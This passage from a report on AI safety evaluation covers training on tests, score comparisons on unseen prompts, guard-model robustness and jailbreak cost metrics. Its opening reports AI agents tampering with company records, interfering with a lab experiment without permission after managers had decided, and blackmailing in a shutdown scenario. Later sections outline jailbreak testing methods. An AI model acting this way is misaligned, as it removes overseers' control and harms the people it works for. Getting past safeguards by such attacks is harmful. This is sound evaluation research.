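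Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in scenarios the old test didn't cover. In one, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to clean up a file that records a suspicious $35,000 payment to him. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with the company's records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 2 and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another, an agent objects to an experiment at an AI lab after the lab's managers have made their decision. Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Opus 4.5 in 8, though they always told the team what they had done.

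None of these three models had trained on the near-copies, so a model can have serious faults despite a perfect score, even when its lab has done nothing to inflate that score. But Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their results. Twenty runs are too few, and the researchers had developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, including Opus 4.5, until something went wrong. A model may have a low rate only because they didn't find a scenario that would expose its faults.

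### When training on the test is sensible

Kutasov and colleagues think it still makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals). If a certain role-play opening reliably gets a model to explain how to make a bomb, the lab should train on that opening. A test with many variations on that opening measures the whole fault, so a jump from 60% to 99% safe responses is a real gain. The result is misleading only if the lab presents it as evidence about jailbreaks in general.

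Blackmail was a different kind of problem because the scenario was useful for revealing a broader weakness. Hardly anyone worries that a customer's AI will encounter its exact combination of a shutdown and an affair. Anthropic traced the weakness mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and left out work with tools. Training on near-copies of the scenario mostly stopped the blackmail, but it also made the test less useful to Anthropic itself, since a model with the same weakness could now pass.

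A reader can usually tell from what a lab claims whether a score on a test it trained on is enough evidence. A high score on one known trick supports the claim that the lab has fixed that trick. A claim that the model is honest or trustworthy needs evidence from situations the lab did not train for.

### Looking for the gain on another test

The rule that follows is to ask whether the gain appears on a test that did not guide the training. It helps to express each gain as the share of the remaining failures that the lab has removed:

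**share removed = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)**

Suppose Lab A's old model scored 90% on a public refusal test and its new one scores 98%. Failures fell from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 80%. Suppose also that on a second refusal test, which Lab A did not use in development, the score rose from 85% to 86%, which reduced failures by about 7%. Most of the improvement on the public test is then probably specific to that test. If the second score had risen to 95%, failures would have fallen by 67%, and safer behaviour would be the better explanation. The two reductions needn't match exactly, because some tests are harder to improve on than others.

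*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the same measure in an experiment on small open models from other developers. This was also largely Anthropic's work, but the tests were public. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods, tried them, looked at the scores and tried again. When one team of agents aimed at a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, its best method removed 70.9% of the failures on that test. On two other tests of the same weakness, the method scored 2.0% and −11.9%, and the negative score means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

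Jailbreak tests gave a similar result. Three teams each worked on a different test, and all raised their scores. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning method on three tests the team had not aimed at, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero. Aiming at one test also rewarded models for refusing everything. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for causing too much over-refusal removed 80.1% of the failures, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. A lab's over-refusal score is therefore needed to judge a large gain in refusals.

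The agents achieved this without seeing the test questions. They knew the names of the tests and the scores, and a monitoring model checked their code to keep test data out of the training. Keeping whatever raised the score was enough to fit the test. A lab can therefore tune its model to a benchmark and still say truthfully that it never trained on the benchmark's questions. "Guided the training" has to include using the score to choose between methods or between versions of a model.

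This applies to Anthropic's experiment as well. The researchers tried many datasets and compared them by their results on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, so the 1% for the advice data is the result of a search. The audit is better evidence that the advice worked, and will remain so only as long as nobody uses it to pick the next dataset. The safest test is one written after training has finished, like some of OpenAI's agent tests for GPT-6 Astra. Where a system card omits what guided the training, outsiders can still compare results on published and unseen prompts.

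Training against several tests did produce general improvement. When the agents targeted three to five tests of the same failure, models trained with their leading methods also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never knew about. This held for all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, including deception, sycophancy and invasion of privacy. A lab that has trained against a wide range of tests may therefore have a safer model, and improvement on a test outside that range is good evidence that it does.

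Small differences between high scores may mean little. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents' methods for reducing deception by test score, then audited four of the resulting models in longer conversations, where a lower score is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, the model from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the one from the top 5.7. For hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, moving from the middle of the ranking to the top improved the audit score little or not at all. Because they audited only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefit levels off or continues too slowly for them to detect.

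## Comparing results on published and unseen prompts

An outsider can check for test-specific tuning without seeing any training data. They write new prompts to the same specification as the published ones, test both labs' models on both sets, and compare how far each model's score drops. The score of a model tuned to the published prompts should drop more on the new ones.

The specification covers everything except the prompts: the categories of harm, the number of prompts in each, the language, the style of attack and the rule for what counts as a failure. The outsider should also rerun the published prompts instead of copying the 98% from Lab A's system card. Otherwise the drop in Lab A's score would include the effect of switching from its harness and judge model to the outsider's. The outsider must keep the new prompts from both labs until testing is over.

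Suppose the results look like this:

| | Published prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| Lab B | 92% | 89% | 3 |
| Difference | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Lab A's lead shrinks from six points to one because its score drops by five points more than Lab B's. There are two possible reasons for a difference in drops, apart from noise:

**difference in drops = (A's tuning gain − B's tuning gain) + (extra difficulty for A − extra difficulty for B)**

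If the new prompts are harder than the published ones by the same amount for both models, the second bracket is zero, and Lab A gained about five points more from tuning than Lab B did.

With 1,000 independent prompts in each of the four cells, the standard error of the difference between the two models' drops is √[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11)/1000], or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval is 1.7 to 8.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts per cell, the interval would be about −5 to 15 points, which includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually narrow the interval.

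The remaining one-point lead has an interval of about −2 to 4. The new prompts therefore provide no good evidence that Lab A's model is safer, but they don't prove that the two models are equally safe either.

The calculation also can't detect tuning that both labs have done to the same extent. If each had gained five points from it, both scores would be too high and the drops would still match. That would matter to someone deciding whether either model is safe enough to use, though not to someone choosing between the labs.

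### Whether the new prompts are equally harder for both

A lower score on unseen prompts is weak evidence of tuning on its own, because the new prompts may be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and reworded questions from four tests of ability. On one test, rewording alone lowered scores by about 21 points even for the models they used as a clean baseline. Comparing two labs' drops removes this problem only if the extra difficulty is the same for both.

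Rewording prompts can change a model's safety score even when the underlying requests stay the same. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks into four other forms, including a machine paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Translation raised GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 13.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. An outsider who used the translations as the unseen set would find that the two models' changes in score differed by 13 points. Tuning to the English prompts can't explain Gemini's 7.1-point share of that difference, because Gemini did better on the translations.

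Averages also hide changes in how models answer individual requests. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and a harmful one in at least one other form. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times for two of the models at temperature zero, no safe answer became harmful, so the changes came from the wording. A new set with many prompts and varied phrasing will average out some of these wording effects, but not a model's general weakness in, say, Chinese.

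Control prompts can measure the extra difficulty directly. Opoku and Banahene (2026) use them in *CleanScore* for tests with right and wrong answers. They write questions in the style of the public test, never publish them, and reword them the same way they reword the public questions. No model can have seen either version, so any difference in a model's scores on the two versions comes from the rewording. If Lab A's model dropped two points more than Lab B's on such controls, an outsider would subtract those two points from the five.

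The correction requires many questions because the controls add noise. In simulations based on a school mathematics test, Opoku and Banahene gave a model a ten-point advantage on the public wording. Their full procedure detected this advantage in only 5% of audits with 200 public questions and 60 controls, and in 58% of audits with 800 public questions and 200 controls.

### The ceiling problem

Whether two models have faced an equal increase in difficulty also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of failure rates. Suppose Lab A's score falls from 99% on published prompts to 97% on unseen ones, while Lab B's falls from 90% to 80%. Lab B has lost ten points and Lab A only two, but Lab A's failure rate has tripled, from 1% to 3%, while Lab B's has doubled, from 10% to 20%. A model that starts near 100% can lose few points even when its failure rate rises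 several times over.

Log-odds allow for this. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of safe answers to unsafe ones:

| | Log-odds, published | Log-odds, new | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, 99% to 97% | 4.60 | 3.48 | 1.12 |
| Lab B, 90% to 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.81 |

So Lab B lost more in points and Lab A lost more in log-odds. Economists face the same problem with this calculation, which they call difference-in-differences. They must assume that two groups would have changed equally without the cause under study. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, warns that if this assumption holds for plain values, it generally fails for their logarithms, and vice versa.

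Percentage points, not log-odds, are the right scale for questions about consequences, because harm depends on the number of unsafe answers. If users send a million requests like the new prompts, Lab B's model will give 200,000 unsafe answers and Lab A's 30,000. Percentage points also show how much of a published gap remains on new prompts.

Log-odds are usually better than percentage points for judging whether one lab has tuned more than the other, especially when the models start from different levels. In the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, a harder question lowers everyone's log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose neither lab has tuned its model and the new prompts are harder by one unit of log-odds. Lab A's score would fall from 98% to about 95%, and Lab B's from 92% to about 81%. Comparing these drops in percentage points would wrongly suggest that Lab B had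 tuned far more than Lab A.

However, log-odds are noisy when scores are near the ceiling, because they depend on a handful of failures. With 1,000 prompts per cell, Lab A's extra loss of 0.31 in the table has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.1. The results are therefore compatible with the unseen prompts being harder by the same amount for each lab, with no difference in tuning.

The original example is more convincing because Lab A lost more than Lab B on both scales. Lab A fell from 98% to 90%, a loss of 1.69 in log-odds, while Lab B fell from 92% to 89%, a loss of 0.35. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) argues that such comparisons are more credible when they don't depend on the choice of scale. If the drops rank differently on the two scales, they aren't enough reason to accuse either lab of tuning.

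### How new the prompts should be

Rewording the published prompts is the easiest way to make a new set, but it can miss most of the effect of training on a test. Opoku and Banahene trained four small open models on 100 questions from the mathematics test and left another 100 out. Relative to the questions left out, accuracy on the trained questions rose by 25 points in the original wording and by 19 points in paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would have shown only the 6-point difference between these gains.

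Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison missed 76% of the gain, but the interval runs from 50% to 113%. Their models were also small, the training was deliberately concentrated, and refusing a harmful request is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. Still, the result is a good reason to write prompts that ask for something different within the same category. If a published prompt asks for a phishing email from a bank, a new one could ask for a fake invoice from a supplier.

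Mathematics has a precedent in GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the style and difficulty of a public test. According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy fell on the new problems by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others.

Even new prompts may resemble the training data too closely. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes tests whose items are new and secret but follow a pattern so common in training that a model can bypass the intended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its blackmail test, might have scored just as well on new scenarios written to that test's specification. A small drop in score from published to unseen prompts is evidence that a lab hasn't relied heavily on the published ones, but ruling out tuning to the test's general style takes a different kind of test, such as a held-out audit.

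Prompts can also be too different from the published ones, in which case a large drop may have little to do with tuning.

### The guard models that fell by up to 57 points

Some of the largest recorded drops in accuracy from published to new prompts come from a study of guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless before a chatbot answers them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared the models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The last column below shows an estimate of the drop on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals.

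| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
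| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The estimate matters because the two sets had a very different mix. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, such as a question about planning a child's birthday party, compared with only 10 of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B let through 97% of harmless prompts but caught only 22% of harmful ones. It therefore scored well on a large part of the public set and badly on nearly all of the new one. On harmful prompts alone, its drop of 26 points disappears. (The estimates are ranges because they allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.)

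Qwen3Guard's score still falls after this correction, but the new prompts were also subtler. A typical public prompt was a request for a script to hijack someone's computer and mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a person claiming to work for a vendor asked how to get into the vendor database. Some of the new prompts are debatable as safety tests. For example, the guards were supposed to block a customer's plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death.

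The 57-point drop therefore reflects both overfitting to familiar prompts and the greater difficulty of the new ones, and the study can't separate the two. Young acknowledges that the drops don't prove that any model had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also written for the study, in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Comparing drops helps somewhat, since every guard model faced the same prompts. The fairest comparison for Qwen3Guard is with a model that started at a similar level, such as Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. Qwen3Guard's drop was 19 points larger than Granite-Guardian's, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 31 if we treat the samples as independent. Its loss in log-odds was also larger. Qwen3Guard seems to have depended more on what the public prompts had in common, possibly because of its training data or a weakness to requests in professional language.

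Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked about half of the harmful prompts and a third of the harmless ones. It distinguished the two so poorly that it had little accuracy to lose when the prompts changed. Its small drop is therefore weak support for Young's suggestion that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new kinds of attack are likely.

### When new prompts change the ranking

If two models swap places on the new prompts, the choice between points and log-odds no longer matters, because both scales put the models in the same order. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) found such a swap after regenerating the prompts of a public 2024 safety benchmark and testing 14 models on both versions in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means refusing everything, Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and Grok 4.3 only from 0.74 to 0.72, so the new prompts would have changed a buyer's preference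 from Kimi to Grok.

The same judge model graded both sets, so the difference in scores can't be due to a change of judge. But half of the new prompts began with an added appeal to authority, and the new version covered 21 extra categories of risk. Kimi may have been tuned to the old prompts, or it may be more likely to comply when a prompt appeals to authority. Testing it on the new prompts without the added appeals would help distinguish between these explanations.

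GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions because filters in the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which developers use the models, blocked every prompt before it reached either model. The lack of a drop is evidence about the filters and doesn't show whether either company had tuned its model. Comparing log-odds doesn't help in such cases, since a score of 100% has infinite log-odds.

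In tests of ability, new questions have changed rankings much less. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original questions and on newly written equivalents, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.972, where 1 would mean identical orders. *GIM* (2026), another test of ability, reports a correlation of about 0.97 between estimates from public and private questions across 47 model configurations. Unequal tuning can still greatly affect a single model's rank. When Xiao and Cheng added a model that had been deliberately trained on the mathematics test, it fell 17 places on reworded questions.

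Safety rankings have been less stable. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) built a system that generates fresh prompts for tests of safety, over-refusal, hallucination (stating false information as fact) and privacy. They compared models' ranks on these prompts with their ranks on an existing collection of tests with fixed prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

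| What the tests measure | Agreement, static and fresh | Agreement between fresh sets | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.65 places |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 3.50 places |
| Safety, all nine static tests | −0.02 | 0.93 | 6.95 places |
| Safety, seven refusal tests only | 0.67 | 0.93 | – |

In the over-refusal ranking, the largest move was seven places. GPT-4o fell from third to tenth, and one of Google's Gemma 4 models rose from twelfth to fifth. In the hallucination ranking, the largest move was nine places.

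The static safety ranking predicted the fresh ranking no better than a random one would, mostly because the static score included tests of a different behaviour. Seven of its nine tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, as the fresh prompts did. The other two scanned the model's answers for harmful language, and models that did well on them tended to do slightly worse on the fresh prompts. When Deniz and colleagues left those two out, the agreement between the rankings rose to 0.67. A shared specification would have prevented this mismatch.

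Deniz and colleagues generated each set of prompts three times. Rankings from different fresh sets (the table's third column) agreed more closely with each other than with the static rankings, so ordinary variation between sets of prompts doesn't seem to explain all the change in rankings. Tuning to the static prompts may explain some of the rest, but so may differences in topic, attack style and grading.

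These ranks are better evidence than the sizes of the drops because the system favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which widens the gaps between their scores. For safety, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 14 points on the static tests to 48 on the fresh prompts. The individual scores also need checking, because the paper gives two very different safety rates for some models under the same judge, such as 85.5% and 13.5% for Gemma 3 27B.

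A change of task can easily be mistaken for tuning to the published test, as the privacy results from Deniz and colleagues show. They put personal details into legal and medical documents and used six kinds of request to try to extract them. When asked to redact a document, Microsoft's Phi-4 leaked details in 0.1% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 57.4%. When asked to paraphrase one, Phi-4 leaked them in 99.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 82.0%. If a published test consisted mostly of redaction requests and an outsider's new set mostly of paraphrasing requests, Phi-4 would score far better than DeepSeek-R1 on the published test and well below it on the new set, even if Microsoft had never seen the published test.

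## Giving every model the same testing effort

Two models can get the same score on one set of prompts even though one is much harder to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) gives an example from tests by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. FAR.AI sent 360 seriously harmful requests to four leading models, ten times each, and counted a request as a failure if any of the ten answers gave real help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on one request each. The testers then combined the requests with jailbreaks. Of 500 attacks assembled by an expert, 231 worked reliably on Gemini and none on GPT-5.6 Sol.

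A low attack success rate can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. But the attacks were single messages built from xAI's internal templates, so a reader can't judge how hard they were to resist.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares how the same 15 models handle single-message attacks and attacks that continue over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while the rates for three Amazon models fell. Because the changes varied so much between models, a reader can't use one lab's result from a light test to estimate what a heavier test would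 have found.

### Measuring what a failure costs

It helps to report how much money or time testers had to spend to find each failure. Suppose each attack costs $4 and one in 20 causes a failure. A tester who tries 100 attacks finds about five failures and one who tries 1,000 finds about 50, but both spend about $80 per failure.

This measure also stops rewarding labs for testing too little. A lab that finds no failures can report only a minimum for the average cost of finding one, which is roughly a third of what it spent (by a standard statistical rule for zero successes, at 95% confidence). If it spent $300, it can claim only that a failure costs more than about $100 to find. To claim $10,000, it has to spend about $30,000 without finding a failure.

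The cost still depends on the attackers' skill and methods. Two labs' costs are comparable only if the same attackers, or equally good ones, tested both models.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI gave every model the same testing effort by using the same 1,500 attacks on each. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester composed the other 500. There were 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

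Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million runs. The testers used a three-stage filter instead, applied separately to each model and domain:

1. They tried each attack on 8 requests from the domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker can reuse for almost any request in the domain.

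The first stage took 240,000 runs. It would rarely have discarded a good attack, because one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
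| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

Random attacks on Grok succeeded 63 times in 1,000, or about one in 16, so at $58 per success each attack cost roughly $3.65 to test. For Gemini, about one in 56 succeeded, and each attack cost roughly $5. The difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the attacks as independent, the 95% range is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

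The dollar figures also depend on what each company charges for its model. Gemini cost almost five times as much to break as Grok, but took only about 3.5 times as many attacks. The rest of the difference is the higher cost of testing each attack. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would become half as expensive to break with no change in its safeguards, so readers should look at the number of attacks as well as the cost.

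For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, zero successes in 1,000 attacks means the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attacks. This limit applies only to attacks made by the same recipe.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, overstates what the $58 bought. It describes $58 as the price of an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. In the paper, an attack counts if it is universal in just one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

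### The price for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate a second price, for someone who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first reliable one. In simplified form, the price has four parts:

**price = cost per request × requests per attack × attacks tried per success × redundancy factor**

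The average number of requests per attack depends on whether the attacker screens out weak attacks first. A careful attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and continues only if at least half succeed. The attacks that survive are tested on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates. If a tenth of the attacks survive, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 requests per attack. An attacker who skips the first test uses 103 requests on every attack.

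The third part is the number of attacks in the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. Attacks that barely reach the 75% threshold count for less than attacks that almost always work.

The redundancy factor raises the price when successful attacks resemble each other. For each pair of attacks, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every attack uses. For a group of *n* equally reliable attacks in which every pair has the same overlap *r*, their formula simplifies to:

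**redundancy factor = 1 + (n − 1) × r**

For ten successful attacks, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if their overlap is 0.5, and 10 if they are identical, which counts them as a single attack. The correction would raise a price of $100 to $550 in the second case and $1,000 in the third.

The correction is debatable. Someone drawing attacks at random from FAR.AI's pool would find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. But an attacker with a different pool might lack the idea that the copies share, and a developer might be able to block all ten with a single fix. The corrected price therefore measures how widespread a model's weaknesses are better than it predicts what an attacker would spend.

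These are the corrected prices for the careful attacker using random attacks:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

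An attacker who skipped the first test would pay about 5 to 11 times as much to break Grok or Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the 75% threshold, the size of the tests and other assumptions, the prices changed a lot, but Grok was always the cheapest model to break and Gemini the second cheapest.

Readers can rely on the ranking of the models, but the order of the domains is less stable. In its launch statement, FAR.AI named cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the corrected table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which testers broke Grok.

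The $14,200 figure appears in every cell without a success, whatever the model's price per request. It stays the same even for the attacker who skips the first test, although the formula would give that attacker a minimum about 13 times higher. It therefore looks like one shared cap, not a separate estimate for each model, and can't show whether Claude or GPT is better defended. It is also a limit on the average cost. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries and so pay much less than average.

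### What could change the ranking

More skilled testing found many more failures in both models, but Grok still failed more often than Gemini. The share of attacks that became universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% with random attacks to 77% with expert ones for Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Random and expert attacks also found nearly the same weak points across the two models' domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The relative gap between the models narrowed, however, from 3.5 times as many failures for Grok under random attack to 1.7 times as many under expert attack.

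The automated grader was strict, and it missed 23.6% of the real successes among 600 answers that human testers labelled. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded at 75%. It missed 33% in biology, so at that rate even an attack that always worked would be recorded at about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same grader recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the empty biology column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

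These errors probably don't explain the gaps between models. The grader missed similar shares of successes for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). Human graders also found no successes among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, close relatives of the two models that withstood every attack. False alarms were rare, at 2.3%, so they couldn't have raised a useless attack's score above the 75% threshold.

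Differences in settings don't explain the ranking either. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level throughout. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at only a medium level in the first stage and still withstood every attack.

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response. FAR.AI left them out because they cost more to run. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Leaving them out therefore probably helped Claude and GPT more than Grok and Gemini, which fixed attacks had already broken.

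A price also doesn't show how much harm a jailbreak can do. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. FAR.AI's test partly covers the last two.

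FAR.AI also did not test harmless requests. Filters around Claude Fable 5 correctly blocked all 360 of the plain harmful requests before they reached the model, but the test did not measure how often the same filters would block harmless questions, such as a chemistry teacher's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched in December, that combines common attacks with a check on whether models still answer harmless requests.

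### Tuning to a published standard

FAR.AI turned its attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards and sent developers the unredacted report before publication. It wants them to fix the weaknesses, and suggests generating millions of attacks from the same techniques to improve safeguards. The 67 techniques have more than 100 million valid combinations, so a developer can't memorise them all, but it can train its model against the techniques themselves. The model would then be safer against those techniques, but its next result could still exaggerate its resistance to others. FAR.AI says it held back some attacks, which would make a useful second test.

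*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, by the security company F5, ranks Grok 4.7 High third with a score of 93.31, just above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The score could mean that xAI has greatly improved its defences since FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, that F5's attacks are easier to resist than FAR.AI's, or that xAI has tuned its model to F5's attacks.

### Evidence that spending on defences worked

In the July tests, the companies that had invested longest in defences had the best results. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of protection. Anthropic introduced its layered filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

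Four companies are too few to prove that the spending caused the difference, but the pattern within each model also suggests that companies get protection in the areas where they spend money on it. Gemini's filters blocked 97% of the technical biology requests and none of the cyber ones, and random attacks broke Gemini in cyber but not in biology. Expert attackers found ten biology jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other domains stayed about the same or rose.

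### Newer models and other testers

The July results are too old to guide a choice between current products. xAI released Grok 4.6 two weeks after the leaderboard's launch, and the other three developers have since released newer models too.

In the November results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which used private prompts, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 on average to break Astra once and about 18 to break Gemini. For biological weapons, the success rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI is still ahead of Google by a factor of two to four, but the gap was much larger in FAR.AI's test. We can't tell from the two tests whether the gap has narrowed, because Gray Swan counts a single break, while FAR.AI required success on most requests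 in a domain.

The amount of testing effort in one attempt varies with the tester. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. Two labs that each report "1,000 attempts by outside testers" may therefore have hired testers with very different levels of skill.

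### Hours needed to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute has used its own team's time as a rough measure. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave three comparisons, without naming the models:

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Kinds of request to one model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
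| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it had tried. Had Davies reported only whether it succeeded, all the models would have scored the same.

The biology result fits the pattern in FAR.AI's test, and Davies also credits company investment. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Davies saw much larger gains where companies had added separate filters or special training.

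Time is an imperfect measure. The team broke the older model in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that figure leaves out the work of inventing the attack. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports a similar case, in which FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for the previous version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new one without any changes. The institute's attackers have also improved over the two years, so a newer model that takes as long to break as an older one may be better defended.

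Luck also affects the comparison if the time to break each model comes from a single search. Suppose two models are equally easy to break and the chance of success is the same in every minute. The second would still take at least ten times as long as the first in one comparison out of 11. It would take at least 42 times as long, the ratio of 7 hours to 10 minutes, in one out of 43. A tenfold difference between two labs' models is therefore much more convincing if testers have broken each model several times.

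### When weak testing hides a dangerous ability

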